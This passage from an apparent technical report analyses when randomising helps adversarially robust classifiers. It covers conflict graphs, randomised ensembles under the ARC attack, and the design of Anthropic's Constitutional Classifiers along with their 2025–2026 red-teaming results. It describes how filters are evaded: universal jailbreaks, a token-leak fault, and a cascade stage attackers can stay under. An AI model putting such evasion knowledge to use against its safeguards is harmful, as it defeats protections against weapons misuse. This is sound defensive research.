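The theorem that Meunier and colleagues prove applies to long menus as well as short ones. Let θ stand for a classifier's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, let μ be a probability distribution over θ, and let Q be an altered distribution of labelled inputs that the attacker can reach by moving each input at most ε. Then

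inf over μ of max over Q of the expected loss = max over Q of inf over μ of the expected loss.

Here "inf" means the lowest value that the designer can approach, even if no mixture attains it. The theorem assumes that the loss is measurable, nonnegative and bounded. It also assumes that the loss is upper semicontinuous in the input, which for 0-1 loss means that an input is an error whenever there are errors arbitrarily close to it. A neural network with continuous outputs meets this condition if inputs exactly on the decision boundary count as errors.

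Under these assumptions a worst attack always exists, but a best mixture of classifiers may not, so in general the theorem guarantees only a δ-approximate equilibrium for every δ > 0. If the set of classifiers is finite, there is an exact equilibrium. Either equilibrium may be mixed, and Meunier and colleagues left open exactly when the designer needs to randomise.

Later work has sometimes confused the two papers. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm whose continuous-time version provably converges to a mixed equilibrium. The paper cites Pinot and colleagues for the claim that the game with only a hard limit may lack a pure equilibrium. That claim is true when the menu is restricted, as the two-filter example shows, but the cited theorem is about the game with a penalty.

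### How much a mixture can gain

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues measure the benefit of randomising with a quantity they call the matching penny gap. When a system picks its filter at random from a menu, the gap for a given request is the attacker's best chance of success if it knows which filter was picked, minus its best chance if it doesn't. The gap is zero if one move defeats every vulnerable filter, and positive if no single move does.

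Averaging the gap over all requests gives an exact identity:

risk of the mixture = average risk of its filters − average matching penny gap.

In the two-filter example, the gap is 1/2 for harmful requests, because moving them to one side defeats only one filter. The gap is 0 for benign requests, because moving them to the point 0 defeats both filters. Harmful requests make up half the weight, so the average gap is 1/4 and the mixture's risk is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

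A mixture beats the best single filter available only if its average gap is greater than the difference between its filters' average risk and the best filter's risk. Adding a weak filter raises the average risk, and so the gap the mixture needs, even if that filter fails on different inputs from the others. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) solve the two-classifier case completely in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*. Let s be the share of inputs on which the attacker can defeat either classifier but not both with the same move. Randomising helps exactly when s is greater than the difference between the two classifiers' risks. The best mixture then uses each classifier with probability 1/2 and has a risk of (first risk + second risk − s)/2. They also prove that a mixture of k equally robust classifiers has at least 1/k of their individual risk.

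An example from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues shows that randomizing can help even when a whole family of natural classifiers is available. Requests lie in a plane, ε = 1, and each available filter blocks everything on one side of a straight line. Half of the weight is on harmful requests at (0, 1), and a sixth is on benign requests at each of (−2.7, 1.1), (2.7, 1.1) and (0, −2). The lowest adversarial risk of any such filter is 1/3.

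Two mirror-image filters achieve this. The first blocks the upper right of the plane, including the benign requests on the right, and the second blocks the upper left, including the benign requests on the left. The attacker can make either filter block the lowest benign requests, but must push them up and to the right for the first and up and to the left for the second. Choosing between the filters by coin toss is wrong half the time at each of the three benign points and never wrong at the harmful one, so its risk is 1/4.

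The designer can reduce the adversarial risk to 0 by running both filters and blocking only what both would block. The attacker cannot move the harmful requests out of either block region. At each upper benign point, one of the filters never blocks, whatever the attacker does. No single move takes the lowest benign requests into both block regions. However, the combined block region is a wedge, which a single linear filter cannot produce.

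The gain from mixing can be as large as 1. In another example from the same paper, there is one harmful request and infinitely many linear filters. Each filter's boundary is tangent, at a different point, to the circle of points the attacker can reach. The attacker can defeat any single filter with certainty, but each move defeats only one, so the attacker has no chance against a filter drawn uniformly at random from all of them.

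### Menus that contain their own combinations

A random choice among finitely many filters never helps if the menu they come from is closed, meaning that it contains the union and the intersection of any two of its block regions. The wedge example suggests this condition, which is the one from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues mentioned in the previous section.

The proof replaces the random choice with a weighted vote, as in the previous section, and then shows that the vote is on the menu. An extra vote to block can never turn a block into an allow, so we can describe the vote by listing the groups of filters that suffice to block a request. With three equally likely filters and a majority rule, any two suffice. The block region of each group is the intersection of its filters' block regions, and the vote blocks the union of these intersections. A closed menu contains the intersections and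 their union, so it contains the vote.

If the menu is also finite and the assumptions of Meunier and colleagues' theorem hold, that theorem and this result together guarantee a pure equilibrium. As with texts of limited length, an equally robust deterministic filter can replace the equilibrium mixture, and here the menu contains such a filter because it is closed. In the two-filter example, closing the menu adds one filter that blocks everything and one that blocks only from −1/2 to 1/2. Adding the filter that blocks everything restores the pure equilibrium.

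The menu in Theorem 8, which contains every measurable region, is closed. So is the set of all regions where some continuous function is positive, because the maximum and minimum of two continuous functions are continuous. Pinot and colleagues use essentially this second menu in their game. Their pure equilibrium therefore disappears because of the penalty, not because of any restriction on the classifier.

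A much smaller set of classifiers can also be closed under union and intersection. Suppose a company has trained one model that gives each request a harmfulness score, and can now choose only the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off always enlarges the block region, so the union of two block regions is the larger one and their intersection is the smaller one. Both are already available to the company, so choosing the cut-off at random cannot make this filter more robust than the best fixed cut-off.

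A closed menu of filters is sufficient for a pure equilibrium but not necessary. Linear filters do not form a closed menu, but if a line separates benign from harmful requests by a wide enough margin, one linear filter makes no errors even under attack, so randomising cannot improve on it.

### Randomised ensembles under better attacks

Pinot and colleagues built a randomised ensemble, which picks one of several trained networks at random for each input, for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the first network on attacked images (adversarial training) and the second on images altered to fool the first. The ensemble used the second network with probability 0.2. Under attack, it classified 55 per cent of images correctly, compared with 42 per cent for a single adversarially trained network.

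The figure of 55 per cent was too high. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, this training method leaves the second network vulnerable on every image. An attacker can therefore fool the second network even on the 42 per cent of images where the first resists attack, which leaves an accuracy of 0.8 on those images. On the other 58 per cent, the attacker can fool the first network, which leaves an accuracy of at most 0.2. The ensemble's accuracy against the best attack is then at most 0.42 × 0.8 + 0.58 × 0.2, or about 45 per cent.

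Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, had already found the flaw in the attack, which adjusted each image to increase the average loss of the two networks. For linear classifiers, they prove that this amounts to attacking a blend of the classifiers, which the ensemble never uses. The resulting change to the image may fall between the directions that would fool each classifier, and so fool neither. Their attack, ARC, takes the networks one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be used. For each, it moves the image towards that network's nearest decision boundary, and keeps the change unless it makes the ensemble more accurate.

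They retrained the ensemble with five network designs and let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly under attack.

| Network design | Single network | Ensemble, earlier attack | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2 | 59.3 | 44.6 |
| VGG-16 | 49.0 | 57.8 | 42.9 |
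| ResNet-18 | 51.7 | 61.6 | 47.4 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9 | 63.9 | 48.7 |

Against ARC, every ensemble did worse than the single network. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities for the ResNet-20 ensemble, the best choice was to use the first network every time.

They also tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network correctly classified about 87 per cent of the images altered to fool another, which suggests a large matching penny gap. If every alteration could fool only one of the three, a random choice among them would be right about two thirds of the time. Under ARC, however, the ensemble was right on only 15 per cent of images. Some alterations fooled several networks at once, but attacks designed for a single network rarely found them. Testing whether attacks transfer between filters can therefore make randomising look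 much better than it is.

Meunier and colleagues point out that finding the worst-case attack on a mixture is usually NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method always works. A randomised ensemble may therefore look robust simply because the attack used to test it was poor.

Randomised ensembles did better once the training took this into account. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) trained each new network against attacks on the whole ensemble, including the new network itself. A randomised ensemble of four ResNet-20 networks had 46.4 per cent accuracy under ARC, compared with 42.0 per cent for a single network. A deterministic ensemble that ran four networks and combined their outputs reached 46.3 per cent. The two kinds of ensemble were equally close for two other designs. The randomised ensemble ran only one network per image, so it used a quarter of the computation.

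The gain from each extra network was small. Adding a second ResNet-20 network raised accuracy from 42.0 to 44.4 per cent. If the two were about equally robust, the formula for two classifiers implies that only about 5 per cent of images needed a different alteration to fool each network. The attacker could fool the first network on 58 per cent of images, so on most of these a single alteration must have fooled both.

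### Probes and fine-tuned models

Real filters come from restricted menus. A linear probe, for example, is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations and blocks a request when the sum passes a cut-off. Because these probes are all linear in the space of activations, the menu is not closed. Rewording a request moves it in this space in a complicated way, but the wedge example shows that even simple moves can leave a gap between the best single probe and the best mixture.

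With probes, a designer can run two and combine their outputs, as in the wedge example, instead of choosing between them at random. This remedy takes almost no extra computation, because the language model already computes the activations and the second probe adds only a weighted sum. If the designer can run many probes and combine them freely, the menu is closed or nearly closed.

The loss function used in training can hide the gap. Engineers often fit linear classifiers by minimising logistic loss, which is convex in the weights, so averaging two classifiers' weights gives a loss on each input no higher than the average of their two losses. Averaging the weights is therefore at least as good as tossing a coin to choose between the classifiers, and Meunier and colleagues prove that with a convex loss and a convex set of parameters the designer does not need to randomise. The same need not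 be true when counting errors. In the wedge example, averaging the weights of the two linear filters gives a horizontal boundary that blocks both upper benign points. Its adversarial risk is 1/3, no better than that of either original filter, while the coin toss achieves 1/4.

A fine-tuned language model is a much richer classifier than a probe, but it is still limited to the behaviour its fixed architecture can produce. One model may be unable to imitate the union of two others of the same size. A network somewhat more than twice as large can, since it can contain both and compare their scores. More generally, a network large enough to contain M smaller ones can compute any weighted vote among them. Randomising among M filters of one size therefore cannot beat the best deterministic filter of slightly more than M times that size. It can, however, give some of the benefit of a larger filter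 while running a small one.

The size of the benefit for language models is hard to determine. The ensemble experiments described above all used images, and most real filters of this kind would probably be fine-tuned from the same few base models, so they would likely share weaknesses. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues leave open how large the matching penny gap is for common kinds of mixture and how much more complex the deterministic replacements must be.

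Measuring the gap directly would require knowing the lowest risk of any single filter on the menu and the lowest risk of any mixture. But training may not find the best filter, and testing covers only the attacks that somebody thought to try. If a randomised ensemble outperforms a single fine-tuned model, the menu may not be closed, but it is also possible that the single model was poorly trained or that the attack on the ensemble was too weak, as it was in 2020.

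## What changes when a filter has more than two verdicts?

So far the filter has only blocked or allowed requests. A company might also want it to grade harmful requests by severity, or to sort them by type so that questions about malware go to one team and questions about pathogens go to another. It might also want a verdict between blocking and allowing, such as escalating a doubtful request to a slower, more careful check.

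Sorting requests into more categories adds labels, so the filter can be wrong in more ways, and randomising can help even a designer who may use any classifier. Escalation only adds an action, since each request is still either benign or harmful. Under simple assumptions, the designer still doesn't need to randomise.

### Extra actions

Suppose the filter can allow, escalate or block, with these costs:

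| | Allow | Escalate | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign request** | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| **Harmful request** | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

If an attacker can turn a benign request and an equally common harmful one into the same text, a filter that can't escalate has an expected loss of 0.5 on that text. Escalating the text reduces the expected loss to 0.2.

A randomised filter never needs to mix allowing with blocking, because a coin toss between the two has an expected loss of 0.5 for either kind of request. At each text, it needs at most a mix of allowing and escalating, or of escalating and blocking. We can therefore rank all texts by how strictly the filter treats them. However the coin lands, the attacker's best move is to the most leniently treated text within reach if the request is harmful, and to the most strictly treated one if it is benign. The threshold argument for two verdicts then still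 works, except that each deterministic version of the filter has two cut-offs in the ranking, one for escalating and one for blocking.

This assumes that escalation carries a fixed loss for each kind of request. If some disguises get past the second check more easily than others, the loss also depends on the disguise. The single scale may then no longer work, and we would have to analyse the two checks together.

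Extra labels can also leave the game unchanged. If a company blocks both malware and pathogen requests and doesn't mind the filter confusing them, the loss depends only on whether requests are correctly blocked or allowed. The rest of this section counts any wrong label as one error, which is crude for severity levels because being off by one level counts as much as being off by several.

### Conflicts between requests

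Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, represent the game with any number of labels as a kind of graph. Two requests conflict if they have different labels and the attacker can turn both into the same text. The filter sees only that text, so it cannot be right about both. The conflict graph has a vertex for each request and an edge between each conflicting pair. The conflict hypergraph adds an edge for each larger set of requests with different labels that the attacker can turn into the same text.

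The definition needs only a list of permitted rewordings for each request. If requests are points in Euclidean space and each request's list contains every point within ε of it, two requests with different labels conflict when they are at most 2ε apart.

The requests that a deterministic filter classifies correctly whatever the attacker does cannot conflict with one another. Conversely, for any group of requests without conflicts, the designer can build a filter that classifies all of them correctly by giving each text the label of the group members that can reach it. The lowest deterministic risk is therefore 1 minus the weight of the heaviest group without conflicts, and finding that group is a set-packing problem.

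A randomised filter can be right about a request some of the time. Let qᵢ be the probability that it gives request i the correct label when the attacker has chosen the worst rewording, and let wᵢ be the request's share of the total weight. If several requests with different labels can reach one text, their q's add up to at most 1, because the probabilities of the labels at that text add up to 1. Dai and colleagues prove that there are no other constraints, apart from the q's being nonnegative. So

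lowest randomised risk = 1 − max Σ wᵢqᵢ, where the q's in each group of the hypergraph add up to at most 1.

This is the fractional version of the set-packing problem. Requiring every q to be 0 or 1 gives the deterministic version. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) write the randomisation gap as the fractional optimum minus the deterministic optimum.

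### Why two labels leave no gap

With two labels, every conflict is between a benign request and a harmful one, so the conflict graph is bipartite, meaning its vertices fall into two sets and every edge runs from one set to the other.

Suppose all requests have equal weight. A deterministic filter must be wrong about at least one request in every conflicting pair. The attacker can pick conflicting pairs that share no requests and turn both requests in each pair into the same text. Any filter, randomised or not, then makes at least one error per pair on average. By the König–Egerváry theorem, the largest number of such pairs in a bipartite graph equals the smallest number of vertices that touch every edge. The attacker can therefore force exactly as many errors as the best deterministic filter makes, so the game has a pure equilibrium and the gap is zero. For unequal weights, we can treat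 a request with three times the weight as three copies.

For example, suppose one harmful request conflicts with three benign ones, and a second conflicts with only one of those three. The attacker can form two separate conflicting pairs, and a filter that allows everything is wrong only about the two harmful requests, so the lowest risk is 2/5 with or without randomising.

The previous sections reached the same conclusion for texts of limited length by averaging over thresholds. The matching argument also gives a quick way to calculate the lowest risk for a finite sample. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes such an algorithm, which accepts any list of pairs that the attacker can make indistinguishable. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, point out the link to the König–Egerváry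 theorem. They also extend the two-label result to many infinite spaces, provided the two labels have equal weight and the permitted moves satisfy a mild continuity condition.

The theorem fails for graphs that are not bipartite, as rings of conflicts show. With two labels, the labels must alternate around a ring, so the ring has an even number of requests and a deterministic filter can classify every second one correctly. That is half the requests, the same as the average for a coin toss. A ring with an odd number of requests needs at least three labels, and no deterministic filter can classify half of its requests correctly.

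### A ring of five requests

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with five equally common requests, each of which conflicts with two others. Their requests are points in a plane and have five different labels, but three labels are enough. In this version, the attacker can turn each request into either of two ambiguous texts:

| Request | True label | Possible disguises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benign | a, b |
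| 2 | Malware | b, c |
| 3 | Benign | c, d |
| 4 | Malware | d, e |
| 5 | Pathogens | e, a |

Any three of these requests include a conflicting pair, so a deterministic filter can be right about at most two, such as 1 and 3, and its risk is at least 3/5. If the filter instead tosses a coin to choose between the two possible labels for each ambiguous text, it is right about each request half the time, and its risk is 1/2.

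No filter can do better than the coin toss, because the attacker can send half of each request's weight to each of its two disguises. Each ambiguous text is then equally likely to have either of two labels, so any verdict on it is wrong at least half the time. The coin toss and this attack form a mixed equilibrium, and the randomisation gap is 3/5 − 1/2 = 1/10. There is no pure equilibrium, because an attacker who moves first can force a risk of only 1/2, while a deterministic filter that moves first has a risk of at least 3/5.

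Now suppose the company only wants to block or allow requests. Requests 4 and 5 no longer conflict, since the filter should block both. A filter that blocks everything is wrong only about requests 1 and 3, so its risk is 2/5. Randomising cannot lower this risk, because the attacker can still pair request 1 with 2 and request 3 with 4. The requests and disguises are the same as before, so the need to randomise came entirely from requiring the filter to tell malware from pathogens.

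The threshold argument fails in the three-label version because a single blocking probability no longer describes what the filter does with a text. Applying a cut-off to each label's probability separately does not always give exactly one label. At text b, where benign and malware each have probability 1/2, a cut-off below 1/2 would assign both labels and a cut-off above 1/2 would assign neither.

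### Which patterns of conflict can produce a gap

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that the gap is zero unless the conflicts contain at least one of these patterns:

- an uncovered clique, which is a group of requests that all conflict with one another although the attacker cannot turn all of them into one common text
- an odd hole, which is a ring of five, seven or any larger odd number of requests with conflicts only between neighbours
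- an odd anti-hole, which is the reverse of an odd hole, so that each request conflicts with every other except its neighbours in the ring.

None of them can occur with two labels.

The smallest uncovered clique has three requests. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022) worked out this case in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, and Dai and colleagues did so independently. If three equally common requests with different labels sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, the attacker can bring any two of them together once ε reaches 1, but all three only once ε reaches 2/√3, or about 1.155.

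| Attacker's budget ε | Lowest deterministic risk | Lowest risk with randomising |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From 1 to just under 1.155 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1.155 and above | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Randomising helps only in the middle row, where each disguise leaves two possible labels and a coin toss picks the correct one half the time. With a larger budget, the attacker can leave the filter with three possible labels, and a random guess is then no better than always giving the same label.

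The result in the middle row also depends on the weights. If one request has at least half of the total weight, the best filter gives that request's label wherever the request can reach, without randomising. Otherwise the lowest randomised risk is still 1/2. For example, with weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the attacker can bring together 0.25 from each of the first two requests, 0.15 from each of the first and third, and 0.1 from each of the second and third. This uses all the weight and leaves two equally likely labels at every meeting point. The best deterministic filter has a risk of 0.6.

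The same is true of the ring. If request 1 has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, a deterministic filter that is right about requests 1 and 3 has a risk of 0.3, and no randomised filter does better. Whenever a set of requests contains one of the three patterns, some choice of weights produces a gap, but others may not. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that a computer can check for the patterns in polynomial time. Deciding whether the gap reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so no known efficient method always works.

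How the attacker's budget is measured also matters. If it limits each coordinate separately, the attacker can reach a box of points around each request. When every two boxes in a group overlap, all of them share a point, so uncovered cliques cannot occur, though odd holes and anti-holes still can.

### How large the gap can be

The gap between deterministic and randomized filters grows with the size of the uncovered clique. Suppose there are K equally common requests with K different labels, and the attacker can move any two of them, but never three, to the same point. A deterministic filter can be right about only one request, so its risk is 1 − 1/K. A filter that tosses a coin between the two possible labels at each such point has a risk of 1/2, whatever K is. With ten labels the risks are 0.9 and 0.5, and as K grows the gap approaches 1/2.

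This example needs as many labels as requests. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also give a construction in which the number of labels grows much more slowly, roughly as the square root of the number of requests. It can start from the ring of five, and each step combines six copies of the existing graph. This multiplies the number of requests by six, but the size of the largest group without conflicts by at most four. The share of requests that a deterministic filter can be right about therefore falls by at least a third at each step, while a coin toss is still right half the time. After five steps there are 38,880 requests, and the gap between the two is at least 0.44.

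The gap between the randomised and deterministic filters can never reach 1/2. If we count only conflicts between pairs, a standard result on linear programs says that some best solution has every q equal to 0, 1/2 or 1. Requests with q = 1 do not conflict with one another, so a deterministic filter can be right about all of them. On the requests with q = 1/2, the randomised filter gets half of the total weight, and the deterministic filter can always be right about at least one, so it falls behind by less than half of that weight. Counting conflicts in larger groups as well cannot improve the randomised filter, and it does not change the deterministic one, because conflicts between pairs already determine which groups of requests it can be right about.

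These examples were built to have large gaps, and ordinary data may have smaller ones. Dai and colleagues calculated lower and upper bounds on the lowest possible risk for benchmark datasets with several labels, and found that the two nearly met at the attack budgets researchers commonly use. Their lower bound applies to randomised classifiers. Their upper bound comes from estimating the minimum size of the largest group without conflicts, and a deterministic classifier can be right about any such group. The close match suggests that randomising would gain little on those datasets. For a safety filter, the gap would depend on how often a disguise leaves two types of harm equally plausible while ruling out the rest, which these datasets don't measure.

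### Do optimal classifiers exist with more labels?

The formulas above are for finite lists of requests. For distributions spread over a continuous space, a best classifier might not exist. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *On the Existence of Solutions to Adversarial Training in Multiclass Classification*, proved that a best randomised classifier does exist for any number of labels, and that it forms an equilibrium with a worst attack. The theorem covers spaces in which every bounded sequence has a convergent subsequence. These include Euclidean space, where Pydi and Jog's theorem already gives a pure equilibrium for two labels.

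The theorem also holds when the attacker is penalised for each move, so it covers the penalised game of Pinot and colleagues. That game has no pure equilibrium, even with two labels, but it has an equilibrium in which the classifier randomises.

García Trillos and colleagues show that when there are two labels and the only constraint on the attacker is a hard limit, thresholding an optimal randomised classifier at almost every cut-off between 0 and 1 gives an optimal deterministic one. They warn that the deterministic and randomised problems may not be equivalent when there are more than two labels, and cite their three-request example.

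García Trillos and colleagues also prove that letting the attacker move a request by exactly ε, rather than only by less than ε, changes the lowest risk for at most countably many values of ε. For example, if a benign and a harmful request have equal weight and lie exactly 2ε apart, an attacker who can move each by exactly ε can bring them together and force a risk of 1/2, while the risk stays at zero if the attacker must move them less. A value of ε chosen without regard to the data will almost never be one where this matters.

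### Losses that score probabilities

Engineers usually train classifiers to minimise cross-entropy rather than the number of errors. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) shows how to calculate the lowest possible cross-entropy under attack for two labels, again from a bipartite conflict graph. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends this to any number of labels and a wide range of convex losses. No classifier of any architecture can have a lower loss under the same attack, so the bounds show how much a trained model could still improve. For a finite dataset, the calculation is a convex optimisation problem. Leaving out the constraints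 from larger groups of labels makes it faster and still gives a valid bound, though possibly a looser one.

With these losses, the classifier does not need to randomize, because the loss depends directly on the probabilities it outputs. In the ring of five, the best classifier always gives each of the two possible labels probability 1/2 at every ambiguous text. Its cross-entropy under attack is log 2, or about 0.69.

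But a filter that routes requests to different teams has to pick one label. If it always picks the most probable label and breaks ties by a fixed rule, it is deterministic, and its risk in the ring is at least 3/5. To achieve 1/2, it must draw the label at random according to its calculated probabilities. So a filter that has to act on a single label still needs to randomise, even if its cross-entropy score is good.

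## How do deployed filters work, and how have they held up under attack?

The best-documented filters in commercial use are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Perez, Sharma and a large team at the company described the original design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025). Perez and Sharma's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published a year later, describes a version that needs much less compute. Both versions guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both either block or allow, so the two-label theory is the relevant comparison.

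### Training a filter from written rules

The designers start with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about which topics are permitted and which are forbidden. The chemistry rules, for example, permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers in every category. The team expands this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and disguising them with known techniques, and another model generates new attacks. Harmless text from contractors helps reduce false alarms. The team then fine-tunes language models to distinguish the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

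Most of the harmful examples are therefore synthetic. In the game's notation, the team constructs its own p1, and the filter's performance in use depends on how closely p1 resembles what attackers send.

The 2025 design had two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. After each token (a word or part of a word) the model wrote, the output classifier estimated the probability that the finished answer would be harmful, and it stopped the answer once the estimate passed a threshold.

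Anthropic tested two systems of this kind. The first, a prototype, held up against human attackers but refused many harmless requests. The company invited 405 people to attack it, offered up to $15,000, and gave them ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The second system was less strict and used less compute, but Anthropic tested it only with automated attacks. It refused over 95 per cent of them, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7 per cent.

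One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain. The cause was a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. The relevant block region is the one the whole system enforces, which can be smaller than the one the classifier computes.

### From two classifiers to a cascade

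Further testing revealed attacks that worked because the two classifiers judged the request and the answer separately. Either can look harmless without the other. Perez and Sharma replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer as it is generated, together with the conversation that led to it.

This change lets the designer choose from more block regions. Suppose the possible requests are r1 and r2 and the possible answers are a1 and a2. The exchanges (r1, a1) and (r2, a2) are harmful, and the other two are benign. A pair of separate classifiers can block (r1, a1) only by blocking r1 with every answer or a1 with every request, and either choice also blocks a benign exchange. An exchange classifier can block both harmful exchanges and allow both benign ones.

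The exchange classifier cost 50 per cent more to run than the old pair, so the team built a two-stage cascade. A small classifier screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a larger one. Because the small classifier never refuses anything, a high false-alarm rate is acceptable. The cascade, newer models and better software together cut the running cost to less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's.

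The small classifier still accounted for about 77 per cent of what remained. The final system replaces it with a linear probe. Perez and Sharma estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

Training a probe for this job is awkward because the labels describe whole exchanges, while the probe must score every token. Many harmful exchanges begin just like harmless ones, so ordinary training would push the score for such a beginning towards 50 per cent. The team averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger a refusal, and gave more weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges with human attackers, roughly 1.4 per cent of attacks got past the best probe. This nearly matched a much larger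 classifier, although the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

The probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. Anthropic therefore combines the two instead of choosing between them at random. If p is the probe's score on an exchange and c is the larger classifier's, the final system blocks the exchange when

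p > s and 0.55p + 0.45c > t,

where s and t are fixed thresholds. The first condition decides which exchanges reach the larger classifier, about 5.5 per cent of traffic. An attacker who keeps p below s never has to deal with the larger classifier at all.

The cascade has several parts, but together they form one deterministic filter with one block region, so the designer is playing a pure strategy. The same request can still lead to a refusal on one attempt and not on the next, because language models usually draw their answers partly at random and the filter reads the answer as well as the request.

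### Where the threshold goes

For the human tests of 2026, Anthropic set the thresholds of its main classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1 per cent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. It does not choose a weight ratio T.

A refusal target usually implies some value of T. Suppose a designer could catch one more harmful request in 100 by refusing one more benign request in 10,000, and chooses not to. That designer gives benign requests at least 100 times the total weight of harmful ones.

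Unlike a weight, however, a strict cap on refusals can create a reason to randomise even when there is no attacker. Suppose a single text makes up 0.2 per cent of benign traffic and every harmful request uses it. Under a cap of 0.1 per cent, a deterministic filter has to allow this text and so misses every harmful request. A filter that blocks it half the time stays within the cap and stops half of the harmful requests. Theorem 8 does not cover this case because it is about minimising a weighted sum of errors without a cap. The effect is probably negligible in practice, because hardly any single text makes up that much traffic and a designer can adjust a threshold in very small steps.

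### The red-teaming results of 2026

For the newer systems, Anthropic again paid outsiders to attack, with eight target questions and top payouts between $25,000 and $35,000. Language models compared each answer the attacker obtained with a rubric, a list of the points that a harmful answer would contain. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as much as an unguarded model's. An attack that succeeded on at least six of the eight questions was a "high-risk vulnerability".

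The table gives the counts for four systems, along with intervals calculated from them for this report. The old system is Anthropic's reconstruction of the 2025 design.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 queries (95% interval) | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.2) | 100 | 0.073% |
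| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 (0.1 to 3.2) | 150 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 (0.3 to 2.1) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 (0.01 to 2.8) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The intervals are based on the assumption that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution. For the exchange classifier, if the expected number were 7.2, there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of finding two or fewer vulnerabilities, and if it were 0.24, there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of finding two or more. Dividing both expected numbers by 226,000 queries gives the interval. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because one skilled person can find several related vulnerabilities.

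The intervals for the old system and the exchange classifier overlap almost completely. The two could still differ, but comparing them directly gives only weak evidence that they do. If they were equally hard to break, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance. The same calculation for the final system gives about 15 per cent. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a result this favourable to them would occur by chance only 4 or 5 per cent of the time. The newer designs as a group are therefore probably harder to break, but the counts are not enough to rank them against one another.

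The conditions also changed between campaigns. For the first cascade and the final system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top payout, shifted the rewards towards universal attacks, gave participants sample questions with rubrics and stopped counting queries against an allowance. Without an allowance, people may send more queries per idea, which would lower the rate per query even if the filter were no stronger.

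Attacks that succeeded on all eight questions are the more serious threat. Participants found four such attacks against the old system and estimated that these took 27 hours of work on average. They found one against the exchange classifier after 100 hours of work, and none against the first cascade or the final system.

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. At 95 per cent confidence, this result is compatible with a true rate as high as about one universal jailbreak every 580 hours.

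That estimate applies only to the kind of people who took part. Perez and Sharma say in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools, although the bounty hunters had found none in 569,000 queries. The bounty hunters' failure to find one in the final system is therefore weak evidence about what a well-equipped expert could do.

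The evidence that the final system saves compute is much stronger than the evidence that it is more robust. It uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, and a little over a thirtieth as much as the old pair. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it would have refused 0.05 per cent of requests. Anthropic compares this with the 0.38 per cent reported in the 2025 paper, but its reconstruction of the old system refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of that improvement came before the new architecture.

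### Later filters and later attacks

Developers have published less about the filters on newer models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has classifiers for cybersecurity as well as biology. Anthropic says that when the cyber classifiers detect a risky request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. A false alarm therefore leaves the user with a less capable answer instead of none. In the minimax model, this reduces the loss from blocking a benign request, which lowers T and enlarges the best block region.

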